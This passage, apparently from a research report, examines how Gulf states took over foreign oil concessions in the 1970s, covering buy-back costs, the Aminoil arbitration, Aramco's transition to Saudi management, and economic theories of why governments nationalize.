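Abu Dhabi also took 60 percent in 1974 and stopped there, so the companies remained as minority owners. At the end of 1975 it was still negotiating occasionally over the other 40 percent, but it planned no change before 1977. Its oil minister, Mana Said al-Otaiba, told Time, "We feel we shouldn't rush things."

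### What a barrel cost in 1974

A larger state share raised the companies' costs even when the posted price did not change, because they had to buy some of the oil they had previously owned. Kuwaiti crude in the third quarter of 1974 is an example. Its posted price that June was $11.545, according to Hansard's *Oil prices*. From July the royalty was 14.5 percent of the posted price. The tax was 55 percent of what remained after subtracting the royalty and the cost of production. That cost was probably close to the 17 cents a barrel that Hansard (1975) reports for Saudi Arabia.

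For each barrel that the company owned, it paid:

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty | 14.5% of $11.545 | $1.67 |
| Tax | 55% of ($11.545 − $1.67 − $0.17) | $5.34 |
| Production | | $0.17 |
| Total | | $7.18 |

The company paid the buy-back price for each barrel that belonged to the state. The Press reported in *Abu Dhabi oil deal* (1974) that Abu Dhabi's buy-back price that quarter was 94.8 percent of the posted price, and Kuwait's price moved with it. At that rate, a barrel of Kuwaiti crude cost the company $10.94, which was $3.76 more than a barrel from its own share of the same wells.

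The average cost of a barrel therefore depended on how the two sides had divided the ownership. If the company bought back all of the state's oil, the result was:

| State's share | Company's own oil, at $7.18 | Oil bought back, at $10.94 | Average cost per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | $7.18 |
| 25% | 75% | 25% | $8.12 |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | $9.44 |

Raising the state's share from 25 to 60 percent cost the company another $1.32 on every barrel. In a field producing a million barrels a day, the state would have gained about $480 million a year. At the compensation rate agreed for Kuwait in 1973, $200 per daily barrel of capacity, the extra 35 percent of that field would have cost the state $70 million. The state would have recovered that money in less than two months, compared with about two years in the similar example from 1973.

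In practice the companies did not have to buy the state's whole share. Abu Dhabi's partners agreed to take 80 percent of it in the last quarter of 1974, and the state oil company sold the rest itself. The companies still handled 88 percent of the output. Buying back less reduced their average cost only slightly, to about $9.23 a barrel on the Kuwaiti figures, and left them with less oil to sell.

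### Why the last 40 percent was worth less

In November 1974 three Gulf states met in Abu Dhabi and raised the royalty to 20 percent and the tax to 85 percent. OPEC adopted these terms, known as the Abu Dhabi formula, the following month. The posted price of Arabian Light fell to $11.25, but the companies' costs rose. Hansard reports that they now paid $9.76 in tax and royalty on each barrel of their own oil, or $9.93 including production costs.

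The state's oil cost the companies only a little more than their own share. The CIA's *Selling Price of Benchmark Crude* (1975) puts the 1975 selling price at $10.46 a barrel, or 93 percent of the posted price. With the state owning 60 percent, the companies' average cost for all the oil was $10.25. A British minister had given Parliament the same figure in November 1974 (Hansard, 1974).

A company that kept its 40 percent therefore saved about 21 cents a barrel compared with buying all its oil from the state. The tribunal that later heard Aminoil's case put the companies' margin under the formula at 22 cents. It observed, in a passage quoted in *Aminoil Revisited* (Hunter and Sinclair, 2005), that this had in effect turned the concessions into service contracts. The companies still held shares, but most of the profit from owning the oil had already gone to the states through tax.

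This helps to explain why BP and Gulf gave up their last 40 percent of the Kuwait Oil Company so cheaply. If the company's capacity was 3 million barrels a day, as the 1973 valuation implies, the $50.5 million they received came to about $42 per barrel of daily capacity, compared with the $200 agreed two years earlier. At full capacity, a margin of 21 cents a barrel would have earned them the same amount in about eleven weeks. They also received a long-term contract for Kuwaiti oil, which was probably worth more to them than the payment.

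The same figures may explain why Abu Dhabi was in no hurry. It would have gained about 21 cents a barrel by buying the last 40 percent, but it would have lost partners who paid their share of new investment.

### Aminoil

By 1977 Aminoil was the last wholly private oil producer in Kuwait. It had produced only about 2.5 percent of the country's oil in 1972, and its heavy, sulfurous crude was expensive to produce and refine. The tobacco company R. J. Reynolds had bought it in 1970 for $40 million.

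Aminoil's contract ruled out one-sided changes much more clearly than most. The 1948 concession ran for sixty years. In article 17, the ruler promised not to annul it by legislation, by administrative measures or by "any other act whatever", except for the few breaches listed elsewhere in the contract. Any change to the terms needed both sides' agreement. Lawyers call such a promise a stabilization clause. Kuwait confirmed the clause in 1961, after becoming independent.

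Kuwait changed the terms anyway, usually with the company's reluctant agreement. A draft agreement of July 1973 raised the tax rate from 57 to 80 percent. The Assembly never ratified it, but Aminoil agreed that December to pay as if it were in force. The government then increased the payments three times in 1974. Because oil prices had risen so much, Aminoil still did well. Its profits grew from about $4 million in 1973 to $40.6 million in 1976, according to the Arbitration Tribunal's *Ad-Hoc-Award, Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)* (1982). (The published text prints these sums as thousands of millions, which must be a mistake.)

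The final dispute was over the Abu Dhabi formula, which Aminoil said would make it lose money on every barrel. In April 1977 it asked for a profit of $18 million to $20 million a year, or about 70 cents a barrel. The government's last offer was $7.5 million, or about 25 cents a barrel, which was close to what the larger companies were getting. Aminoil objected that those companies no longer put up capital or did any refining in Kuwait, so their margin was only a management fee.

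In May the government threatened to shut Aminoil down unless they reached an agreement within a month. Aminoil then changed its proposal, offering to hand over all its assets free of charge and run the operation for ten years as a contractor. The government accepted the idea of a takeover but wanted only to sell the company oil, for three to five years. The two sides also disagreed about what each owed the other. On 19 September 1977 Kuwait ended the concession by decree, took the property and set up a committee to assess "fair compensation". The next day, officials said the state had planned from the beginning to own all of its oil.

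Aminoil went to arbitration, claiming $2,587 million for the termination and another $423 million in royalties and taxes that it said it had overpaid. Unlike Libya, Kuwait defended its case before the tribunal, which issued its award in March 1982.

The majority held that the nationalization was lawful. A state could promise not to nationalize, but only expressly and for a limited period, and the arbitrators would not read such a serious commitment into general wording that covered sixty years. They concluded that the clauses prohibited only confiscation, meaning a takeover without proper compensation. They also found that the concession had gradually changed in character as Aminoil accepted successive new terms, and that by 1977 Kuwait had acquired the right to end it.

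One of the three arbitrators, Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, disagreed with this reasoning, though he accepted the sum awarded. He thought the clauses plainly covered "any measure terminating the Concession before its time", and called it an illusion that money could stop a forced takeover from being confiscation. His reading is closer to the words of article 17, while the majority gave more weight to what had happened throughout the Gulf since 1971.

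Kuwait offered net book value as compensation, as in the Gulf settlements, but the tribunal held that this method suited only recent investments, whose original cost was still close to their replacement cost. It also rejected Aminoil's forecasts of profits for the rest of its sixty-year concession. Instead, it added the depreciated replacement value of the assets to the value of the business as a source of profit, on the basis that Aminoil could reasonably expect to earn $10 million a year.

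| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of Aminoil's business and assets | $206 million |
| Less unpaid royalties, taxes and other debts | $123 million |
| Balance owed to Aminoil in 1977 | $83 million |
| Total with interest at 7.5% and inflation at 10% a year | $179 million |

Hunter, who was one of Kuwait's lawyers, recalls that the government sent the full amount within a couple of weeks, as a cheque in an ordinary airmail envelope.

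BP and Gulf had received $50.5 million for 40 percent of Kuwait's main oil company, and Aminoil received more than three times that for its small operation. More than half of Aminoil's award was interest and inflation, but the remaining $83 million was still more than BP and Gulf had received. BP and Gulf had kept their access to Kuwaiti oil, while Aminoil had lost all connection with the country and so had nothing to protect by accepting a low price.

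### How much of this was agreed?

The 1972 ownership terms lasted one year, from 1 January 1973 to 1 January 1974, the date to which the states later backdated their move to 60 percent. Kuwait's Assembly never approved the terms. By January 1978, when the first optional increase would have raised the states' share to 30 percent, Kuwait and Qatar had full ownership and Saudi Arabia had agreed to buy the rest of Aramco.

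The companies signed an agreement at almost every stage, but how much choice they had varied. Abu Dhabi left its partners with 40 percent when it could probably have taken more. Saudi Arabia negotiated for nearly two years over the last part of Aramco and let its own deadline pass, although the owners knew what might happen if they refused. In Kuwait in 1975, BP and Gulf could bargain over the price and the supply contract, but the government had already decided who would own the company. Aminoil offered to give up its concession, but Kuwait ended it by decree because the two sides could not agree on what would follow.

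Kuwait argued in the Aminoil arbitration that earlier settlements had made net book value the compensation rule for the whole oil industry, so the tribunal had to consider how voluntary those settlements were. In the extract of the award printed in YCA's *The Government of the State of Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil* (1984), the arbitrators acknowledged that the companies had consented under "very strong economic and political constraints", but considered that consent "valid and final" because the pressure did not amount to duress. They refused, however, to treat the prices as a precedent, because they thought some of the large companies might have accepted compensation unrelated to the value of their business to stay on good terms with the state and keep their oil supplies.

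## What did the oil companies keep, and when could the hosts run the industry?

BP and Gulf gave up their last shares in Kuwait's oil for $50.5 million and a contract to keep buying it. By early 1980 BP was taking 450,000 barrels a day and Gulf 500,000, together nearly half of Kuwait's output. Kuwait then replaced their five-year contracts with three-year ones for 75,000 barrels a day each, plus another 75,000 for BP in the first year only. The companies also had to ship half of this oil in Kuwaiti tankers, according to The Press' *Kuwait slashes oil output* (1980).

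When BP's and Gulf's contracts came up for renewal, Kuwait cut the volume going to these former partners by more than three-quarters, while reducing its total production by a quarter. Shell, which had never owned any of the Kuwait Oil Company, lost about half of its supply and kept 175,000 barrels a day, more than twice Gulf's allocation. Former ownership gave BP and Gulf no advantage, because the Iranian revolution had made oil scarce and Kuwait could easily find other buyers.

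### Aramco's owners become contractors

The four American owners of Aramco kept much more. After the takeover, Aramco continued to run the Saudi fields "virtually as a service company", according to GAO's *The Changing Structure Of The International Oil Market* (1982). The government made all major decisions on price and production. Its company, Petromin, sold part of the oil, and the former owners bought and marketed the rest.

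Saudi Arabia and Aramco's owners did not publish the terms of the takeover. The oil historian Daniel Yergin reports in *The Prize* (1991) that the companies were to receive a fee of 21 cents a barrel and market 80 percent of Saudi production. That fee is about what a company had been saving on each barrel by holding a 40 percent share under the tax terms of late 1974. The owners gave up their remaining shares but, on those figures, kept roughly the same margin.

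Aramco produced a record 9.6 million barrels a day in 1980 and had revenues of more than $84.5 billion. If the companies' fee applied to every barrel, it came to about $740 million that year, or less than 1 percent of revenue. In 1949, the owners had made twice as much from the oil as the state did.

Aramco's American owners had lost control of its priorities before they sold their last shares. In 1975 Petromin gave the company a study for a national system to collect natural gas, which Aramco had mostly been burning off, and told it to "build it", an Aramco economist later told McMurray. Aramco estimated the cost at $12 billion to $14 billion. The owners saw little profit in Saudi gas but went along because the government was paying. They were "dead set against" merging 26 local power companies into a regional electricity grid run by Aramco, but Aramco did it anyway. Frank Jungers, the chief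 executive, had championed both projects, and his worsening relations with the owners' representatives on the board contributed to his resignation in January 1978.

Saudi Arabia also depended on Aramco's former owners to sell its oil, which was a disadvantage in a weak market. By August 1982 the four companies thought the official price of $34 a barrel was too high and had let Saudi output fall to its lowest level in a decade. The government was considering other buyers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis may sell oil to companies beside Aramco* (1982). The supply contracts gave neither buyers nor sellers much protection when the market changed. Two years earlier, when oil was scarce, Kuwait had cut off its buyers.

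The relationship outlasted all of these terms. When the kingdom created Saudi Aramco in November 1988, the oil minister, Hisham Nazer, said the technical, administrative and marketing arrangements with other oil companies would continue, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role*.

### When could Saudis run Aramco?

If the Gulf states had to master the oil business before buying it, a state hosting an AI campus might have to master the AI business before buying the campus. If they bought first and learned afterwards, the host state would mainly need the foreign staff to stay. Aramco is the best-documented case. The figures below are from McMurray, except for the state's shareholding.

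| Year | State's share of Aramco | Saudis among all staff | Saudis in senior posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | None | 8,324 of 10,107 (82%) | |
| 1972 | None | | 12% of management jobs; heads of 4 of 44 departments |
| 1974 | 60% | | 366 of 820 supervisors (45%); first vice president |
| 1976 | 60%, with full purchase agreed | 14,837 of 20,067 (74%) | 46% of supervisors |
| 1984 | 100% | 34,226 of 55,819 (61%) | 62% of supervisors; first president |
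| 1988 | 100% | | First chief executive and first chairman |

Saudis could already do most of the daily work at Aramco before the state owned any of it. They made up four-fifths of the staff in 1971, and during the 1970s they filled more than 90 percent of the jobs in the oil fields and processing plants. But very few of them were managers. A 1972 study for Aramco's management projected that, at the current pace, Saudis would hold only 28 percent of executive and department-head posts by 1990.

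Aramco was partly to blame. It paid for Saudi employees to go to college, but in the early 1970s their managers kept as many as 60 to 70 percent of them from continuing past the second year because they wanted them back at work. Without a four-year degree, these employees could not become managers.

Jungers changed this after he took over in late 1973, partly because he expected that the state's new shareholding "could accelerate demands for Saudi management" and wanted candidates to be ready. The number of Saudi supervisors rose by 23 percent in his first full year. A group of senior Saudi employees also complained to Yamani about the slow promotions. By the late 1970s Yamani was following progress on a confidential company chart, which showed the executive posts that Saudis held and those that a Saudi would be ready to fill within two years.

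Ali al-Naimi's career shows that Saudis reached the top of Aramco's management years after the state took ownership. He was one of the four Saudi department heads in 1972 and became a vice president in 1975, when the state already owned 60 percent. He became president in January 1984, ten years after the state acquired its majority and four years after it took full ownership. An American, John Kelberer, remained chairman and chief executive until 1988.

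Saudis' share of Aramco's workforce fell throughout the takeover, from 82 percent in 1971, before Saudi Arabia owned any shares, to 61 percent in 1984, four years after it bought out the last American shareholder. The company was growing faster than it could train Saudis. The number of Saudi employees quadrupled, but the number of foreigners rose twelvefold, from about 1,800 to about 21,600. Most of the foreigners left because oil prices fell. Aramco eliminated 17,000 jobs between 1982 and 1987, and foreigners had held more than 14,000 of them.

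Most of the investment in training also came after the state had a majority stake. Aramco's industrial centers had grown from 1,000 trainees to 5,500 between 1970 and 1975, though the number of instructors only doubled. The company approved a training budget of nearly $300 million for 1980. It hired 327 Saudi college graduates in 1979 and 1980, more than in the previous twenty years combined.

Until the early 1980s, the four American companies did Aramco's advanced exploration and reservoir engineering in the United States and Europe. Aramco brought this work together in a new center in Dhahran, which King Fahd opened in May 1983. So for about three years, the state fully owned the oil fields but still relied on their former owners for much of the expertise needed to extract the oil.

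Production figures are a poor measure of who could run the industry, because output depended mainly on demand. Saudi output rose from 8.2 million barrels a day in 1974 to 9.6 million in 1980, then fell to about 3 million in 1985 as the world used less oil and bought more of it elsewhere. Emergencies are a better test. In May 1977 a fire shut down the huge Abqaiq processing plant. Jungers and one of his vice presidents estimated that repairs would take a month, and the plant was back at full capacity in 34 days. The recovery was fast, but the company was still under American management.

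Saudi managers faced a comparable test in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait and an embargo removed 4.8 million barrels a day from the market. Aramco had mothballed many of its plants during the slump. A committee under M. Yusof Rafie, the vice president for petroleum engineering, reopened 146 wells and 12 processing plants. Production rose from 5.4 million barrels a day in July to 8.5 million by the end of the year. Many of the staff had helped mothball the equipment and knew how to restart it.

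McMurray calls the Aramco handover "the smoothest and most effective transition to national ownership the world had ever seen". Aramco's American subsidiary published his history, so the praise is not independent, but the handover does not seem to have interrupted production. The historian Ellen Wald told Arab News that the company later succeeded because oilmen, rather than government bureaucrats, kept control of it and its money after the takeover. She considered this unique among national oil companies.

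Saudi Arabia therefore had a workforce before it owned the industry, and it acquired most of its managers, engineers and salesmen afterwards. It could do this because the Americans were willing to stay and it could afford to pay them. Most producing states were in a similar position. Stevens wrote in 1974 that few of them could have developed even newly available areas alone, since they lacked technology, markets and money to risk.

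Kuwait was still buying expertise long after it had taken full ownership. BP returned in September 1992, after the Gulf War, under a three-and-a-half-year contract to help with drilling, reservoir management and damage assessment, according to MEES's *Kuwait/BP Finalize Technical Services Agreement* (1992). In 1996 Kuwait decided to renew the contract for another three years. In 2016, more than forty years after the takeover, the two signed a ten-year agreement under which BP could send up to 50 specialists on secondment to the Burgan field. BP now supplied advice for a fee and had no share in the Kuwait Oil Company.

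### Why Abu Dhabi kept its partners

Abu Dhabi stopped at a 60 percent stake in 1974, when it had little to gain from buying the rest. Its partners continued to share the cost of new investment and found buyers for most of the oil. In the last quarter of 1974, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) had only about 132,000 barrels a day to sell on its own, according to figures in The Press.

The state later used the same arrangement in new businesses. ADNOC took 51 percent of a company that liquefied offshore gas, 68 percent of one that processed onshore gas and two-thirds of a fertilizer company, according to *The Oil Experience of the United Arab Emirates and its Legal Framework* (2015). Abu Dhabi seems to have preferred shared ownership, rather than simply stopping short of a full takeover.

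The best evidence for this came forty years later, when the main onshore concession, granted in 1939 for seventy-five years, expired in January 2014. ADNOC could then have kept the whole business without paying for the partners' 40 percent share. Instead, it held the concession alone for a year and then began selling new forty-year rights to the same 40 percent.

| Foreign partner | Share before 2014 | Share by 2017 |
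|---|---|---|
| BP | 9.5% | 10% |
| Total (France) | 9.5% | 10% |
| Shell | 9.5% | None |
| ExxonMobil | 9.5% | None |
| Partex (the Gulbenkian interests) | 2% | None |
| China National Petroleum Corporation | None | 8% |
| Inpex (Japan) | None | 5% |
| CEFC China Energy | None | 4% |
| GS Energy (South Korea) | None | 3% |

BP paid for its 10 percent with new BP shares worth about $2.2 billion. In 1973 Abu Dhabi had bought a quarter of its main concessions, onshore and offshore, for $152 million. Inflation and growth in output make the two prices hard to compare, but the state had clearly bought at a low valuation and resold at a much higher one. When the main offshore concession expired in 2018, ADNOC again kept 60 percent and sold the rest to buyers that included Italian, Chinese and Indian companies.

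The new partnerships brought ADNOC entry fees, technical help and investors from the Asian countries that bought most of its oil. ADNOC had decades of experience by then, so a simple inability to run the fields does not explain them. The old partners had no guaranteed place, and two of the four large companies that had been there since the 1930s lost their shares altogether.

### What the majors lost

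The major oil companies owned 25.5 million barrels a day of the crude they handled worldwide in 1973 and only 9.7 million in 1981, according to the International Energy Agency's count in the GAO study. Yet their share of the market for gasoline, heating oil and other products stayed at about 40 percent. They still owned the refineries and filling stations, and they bought the crude they had once produced for themselves.

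Before 1973 the majors had far more crude than their refineries needed, and they sold the surplus to smaller refiners and to countries without large oil companies of their own. They cut these sales from 6.7 million barrels a day in 1973 to about 0.8 million in 1980, so much of the disruption fell on their former customers, who had to negotiate directly with the producing states.

Continued access to Saudi oil was valuable in the shortage of 1979. For a time, Socal and Texaco were the only majors that could supply all their refineries from oil they owned or had under long-term contract. Both were partners in Aramco, but Exxon and Mobil were also partners and could not do this.

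The companies now earned a poor return on the oil itself but had a fairly secure position in all the later stages of the business. The producing states received nearly all the profit from the wells, but they also took on the risk of a falling price. Saudi Arabia's oil income dropped by about $39 billion in 1982 alone.

### Buying refineries and filling stations

Yamani had wanted the states to share in refining and selling as well as production, but the takeovers gave them no refineries or filling stations abroad. Kuwait Petroleum Corporation's *Our Story* says that in the mid-1970s Kuwait had acquired the fields, the most important part of the industry, but was "still a long way" from an integrated business. Kuwait created the corporation in January 1980 to bring its oil companies together and sell its oil abroad.

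Kuwait acquired the overseas operations it lacked by buying from the companies it had displaced. Between 1983 and 1987 it bought most of Gulf's refining and marketing business in Western Europe and BP's operations in Denmark. It introduced the Q8 brand for its filling stations in 1986 and later bought Mobil's network in Italy. By the mid-2010s it was selling about 300,000 barrels a day of oil products in Western Europe through more than 4,000 stations. It had also bought Santa Fe, an American drilling contractor, in 1981, which gave it some of the oilfield skills it had been hiring.

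Saudi Arabia followed at the end of the decade, after the 1986 price collapse had shown how exposed it was. In September 1987 it could not sell its crude at the official OPEC price, and Nazer told Kelberer to "sell my quota", which was 3.3 million barrels a day. William Littlejohn, an economist at Aramco, devised a method that tied the price to those of other crudes in each region, and the company used it for more than two decades.

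A refinery of its own would give the kingdom a more dependable customer. In 1988 an Aramco subsidiary formed a joint venture called Star Enterprise with Texaco, one of Aramco's former owners. It opened on 1 January 1989 with three large refineries in Delaware, Louisiana and Texas, 48 distribution terminals and more than 10,000 Texaco-branded stations. McMurray explains that a share in such a business came with a long-term agreement to supply it with Saudi crude. Yamani had wanted this partnership in refining and selling twenty years earlier, but the kingdom had to buy into it separately.

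Kuwait went further and tried to acquire a large part of BP, which had owned half of Kuwait's oil industry until 1974. Stock markets crashed in October 1987 while the British government was selling its remaining BP shares, and few investors wanted them. The Kuwait Investment Office, which managed the state's savings from London, bought heavily and within months owned more than a fifth of the company, making Kuwait BP's largest shareholder.

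The British government referred the purchase to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission. The commission concluded in 1988 that an oil-exporting government with this much influence over BP could face conflicts between its own interests and the company's, and that the holding might work against the public interest. Britain told Kuwait to cut its stake to 9.9 percent, and BP bought back the surplus shares in 1989. Kuwait needed the British government's consent to keep a large stake in BP, even though it had been able to set the terms for BP's oil business in Kuwait.

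## Why did governments take over when they did?

When Saudi Arabia agreed in 1972 to buy an initial 25 percent of Aramco, Saudis held only 12 percent of the company's management jobs. This fits poorly with the best-known theory of bargaining between governments and foreign investors, in which a host state grows stronger as it learns the business. The main rival explanations are the price of oil and the example of other producers. A host acquires skill slowly and visibly, but a price shock or a neighbor's success can change its bargaining position within months.

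### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon set out the theory in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a company invests, it is in the stronger position because it has the money, the technology and the customers, it can go to another country, and nobody yet knows whether the project will succeed. A government that wants the investment has to offer generous terms, as Saudi Arabia did to Socal in 1933.

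Once an investment succeeds, the company's bargaining position weakens. The risk that justified the generous terms has gone, so the company's profits begin to look excessive. Its money is now in wells and pipelines that it cannot take away, which *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls "hostages". Meanwhile, local employees and officials learn how the industry works. The government can then demand higher taxes, more local managers or a share of the business, and eventually all of it. Vernon called this an obsolescing bargain because the original terms go out of date as soon as the investment succeeds.

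According to *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987), Vernon accepted that companies regained their early advantages over governments when an industry's technology became more demanding or its plants had to be larger. Kobrin's own example is deepwater oil production, where governments again needed the companies' expertise.

The political scientist Theodore Moran worked out the theory in detail for Chilean copper in *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1974). Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, ran Chile's largest mines. Moran described the government as moving up a learning curve. Once the mines were profitable, the government had a reason to tax them more heavily, but it needed people who understood copper costs and prices to do so. Those people found more to bargain over, which made it worthwhile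 to train others. The journalist Norman Gall noted that the companies helped by developing an experienced Chilean staff.

Chile also acquired its mines in stages. It bought 51 percent of Kennecott's El Teniente mine in 1967, agreed in 1969 to buy 51 percent of Anaconda's main mines, and nationalized the rest in 1971. President Salvador Allende's government then deducted what it called excess profits from the compensation, which left nothing for either company's main mines.

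Kennecott had expected something like this, so it lent the $80 million from its 1967 sale back to the mine and insured the loan with the US government. It also sold copper on long-term contracts to customers in Europe and Asia, and sold banks the right to collect the payments. A government that seized the mine would then face disputes with lenders and customers in several countries. Chile seized the mine anyway, but agreed to repay the loan.

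Moran also thought a government could be strong enough to take over an industry and still choose a bad time to do it. As Gall summarizes the argument, wartime demand from Vietnam was fading and new mines were opening elsewhere, so copper was going from scarce to abundant just as Chile nationalized. Yamani had feared the same for oil in the 1960s.

### Skill and price in one inequality

The core of the theory fits into one inequality, though it is a simplification that neither Vernon nor Moran used. The host gains from a takeover when:

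qV − P > sV

Here V is the value of the output, q is the fraction of that value the host could achieve alone, and s is the host's present share. P is the cost of taking over, meaning compensation plus penalties such as lawsuits, boycotts and lost investment.

Suppose that V is 100, s is 0.7 and P is 15. A share of 0.7 is realistic because, by Shell's figures, governments in the Eastern Hemisphere received about 72 percent of the combined income from each barrel in 1970. The table shows how the result changes with the host's skill and the price.

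| Case | V | q | Host's income after a takeover | Host's income now | Does a takeover pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced host | 100 | 0.6 | 45 | 70 | No |
| Experienced host | 100 | 0.9 | 75 | 70 | Yes |
| Price doubles, host's income fixed | 200 | 0.6 | 105 | 70 | Yes |
| Price doubles, host's share still 70% | 200 | 0.6 | 105 | 140 | No |

The second row shows Vernon's explanation, in which the host learns until it can do nearly as well as the company. In the third row, the host has learned nothing, but a takeover pays because the company is receiving the whole price increase. Either growing skill or rising prices could therefore explain the same takeover.

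The last row shows the limits of explaining takeovers by price. Dividing the inequality by V gives q > s + P/V, so if the host's share stays constant, a higher price favors a takeover only by making P smaller relative to V. In this example, doubling the price lowers the skill the host needs from 0.85 to 0.775. A high price gives an inexperienced host reason to take over only when its contract leaves most of the increase to the company.

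Many contracts leave the company a substantial part of the gain when oil prices rise. Stroebel and van Benthem (2013), in *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, used an industry tax simulator to study 2,468 contracts in 38 countries outside OPEC. They found that payments to governments rose in nearly a straight line with the oil price, and that few contracts had important special terms for very high prices. They treat such contracts as a form of insurance. A company that guarantees the state some income when oil is cheap will want a larger part of the gain when oil is expensive, which is when the state is most tempted to break the contract.

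A government can also respond by increasing its share without taking over. In 1948, according to later testimony to Congress, Saudi officials asked Aramco, "Isn't there some way in which we can get a greater take?" They suggested that Aramco pay Saudi Arabia the income tax it was paying the United States. The 50 percent Saudi tax of 1950 largely achieved this, because Aramco could deduct it from its American tax bill, so the US Treasury bore much of the cost.

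### Kobrin's counts

Stephen Kobrin, a specialist in political risk, compiled the standard record of expropriations in developing countries. He counted "acts", each of which was the forced sale or seizure of any number of firms in one industry, in one country, in one year. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, explains that firms are poor units for comparison, since Peru's seizure of one huge oil company mattered more than Sri Lanka's takeover of any one of its 233 tea estates.

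The record shows 598 acts in 79 countries between 1960 and 1985. They became more common in the mid-1960s, peaked in the 1970s and fell sharply after 1980. Kobrin gave four reasons for the fall:

- By 1976 governments had already nationalized nearly all of the most sensitive industries, such as oil and mining.
- Colonial rule was further in the past, and attitudes to foreign companies had become more practical.
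- Governments had become capable enough to control foreign companies by regulation.
- After the oil shocks, indebted countries needed foreign capital.

The third reason complicates Vernon's theory. A government that knows an industry well can run it better, but it can also tax and supervise a foreign owner better, so it has less need to take over. Kobrin considered this the most important cause of the decline. In the inequality, skill would raise s as well as q.

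Kennedy preferred a political explanation. He found that 28 of the more than 300 governments in the countries studied carried out 374 of the 598 acts of expropriation. Most of the 28 had come to power by coup, revolution or a struggle for independence, in countries where foreigners controlled major industries. He concluded that they were reacting against dependence on foreigners rather than calculating their bargaining power, and warned that debt and privatization could bring expropriation back. Minor (1994) extended the counts to 1992 and found that the decline in expropriations had continued.

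Kennedy's 28 governments include those of Iraq, Libya and Algeria, but not those of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Abu Dhabi. His explanation therefore fits the countries that led the takeovers better than the monarchies that followed, though he adds that the 28 encouraged or pressured more selective governments to act.

Counts of expropriations depend on how the term is defined. *Price or politics* (2006), a study of mining, includes forced share sales and new taxes aimed at a particular investment. The Saudi tax of 1950 could count as an expropriation under that definition, but not under Kobrin's. The study also notes that the existing data are incomplete.

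### Did price or experience matter more?

*Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) is the best-known statistical test. It extends Kobrin's list of oil nationalizations and compares it with oil prices and with measures of how much political institutions restrain rulers. An earlier version, which the three researchers summarized for the economics site VoxEU, covered 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. The published version runs to 2006.

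Their model addresses why a government would seize an oil company when it could tax high profits instead. A tax that rose with the oil price would preserve the company's reason to invest. But the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so the company's only protection is the government's interest in efficient future production. When the oil price is high enough, the immediate gain from seizing the company outweighs that interest.

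As the model predicted, nationalizations were more likely when the oil price was above its long-term trend and when rulers faced few checks on their power. The same pattern appeared within individual countries over time, so it doesn't merely reflect lasting differences between countries.

In *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022) describe how a company can adapt to this risk by postponing part of its investment and the resulting taxes. The government then always has something to lose by breaking the agreement.

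Stroebel and van Benthem tested the effect of experience, which Guriev and his colleagues had not done. They used the total amount of oil and gas a country had ever produced as a stand-in for its expertise. They also criticized the earlier sample for including many countries that produced no oil and so had no oilfields to seize. Mahdavi, a political scientist, instead measured experience by the number of years since a country first produced oil. *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014) covers 62 producing countries and dates each nationalization to the year the state set up a national oil company in which it held the majority.

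| Study | Sample | Effect of a higher oil price | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guriev and colleagues | Oil nationalizations worldwide, 1960–2006 | More nationalizations | Not tested |
| Stroebel and van Benthem | 2,641 country-years with oil or gas production | Annual risk up 0.84 percentage points for a typical price rise | Annual risk up 0.79 points for a similar rise in past output |
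| Mahdavi | 62 producers, 1945–2005 | Annual risk up from about 1% to 4% for a very large price rise | None found for years of production |

(A typical rise here is one standard deviation, and a very large one is three.)

All three studies agree about the effect of price, but they disagree about the effect of experience. This may be partly because they measure experience differently, by years of production or by total past output. A small producer could pump for forty years and learn less than a large one did in twenty. But high total output is also a sign of large investments that the company cannot remove, so it may reflect the "hostages" in Vernon's theory rather than learning. Neither measure shows whether anyone in the country could run an oilfield.

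### Leaders and imitation

Mahdavi also found that nationalizations came in waves. A country was more likely to nationalize if others had done so the year before, especially if they were in the same region. One explanation is that governments learn from earlier nationalizations how the companies and their home governments will respond.

Kobrin argued in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization* (1985) that each successful takeover lowered the penalty the next government expected. When Mexico nationalized its oil in 1938 and Iran did so in 1951, the companies cut both countries off from their markets, which deterred other governments. The North African takeovers of 1971 encouraged them by showing that the companies' sanctions no longer worked.

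The effects of imitation and price are hard to separate statistically, because producers face the same oil price and may nationalize at the same time for that reason alone. Mahdavi's model includes both. Its predicted risk of nationalization rose in 1974 for all 29 countries that had not yet nationalized, and Qatar's rose from 35 to 62 percent. The model is less accurate about individual decisions. It put the risk at 10 percent in 1974 for the United States, which did not nationalize, and at 0.28 percent in 2012 for Uganda, which set up a national oil company that year.

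Iran in 1951 is another poor fit, since oil was cheap and its parliament was fairly strong. Mahdavi attributes the nationalization to anger over an unfair split of the money. He calculates that Iran received 27 percent of its oil revenue in the years before nationalization, while Saudi Arabia received 62 percent and left Aramco alone. But the Saudi figure seems to compare the kingdom's income with the US government's. In 1949, Aramco's owners kept about twice what the kingdom received, so the kingdom's share that year was well below 62 percent.

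Mahdavi's later book, *Power Grab*, puts more weight on the leader's own position. As a review in War on the Rocks explains, a ruler needs money to buy off rivals and pay for security forces, and nationalization can provide it quickly. According to a discussion of the book in the *Texas National Security Review* (TNSR 2021), Mahdavi argues that weak leaders are more likely to nationalize. He also distinguishes states that took over running their industry from those that acquired only ownership. The book's chapter *Why Nationalize?* (Mahdavi 2020) tests the argument by combining his data on national oil companies with structured interviews.

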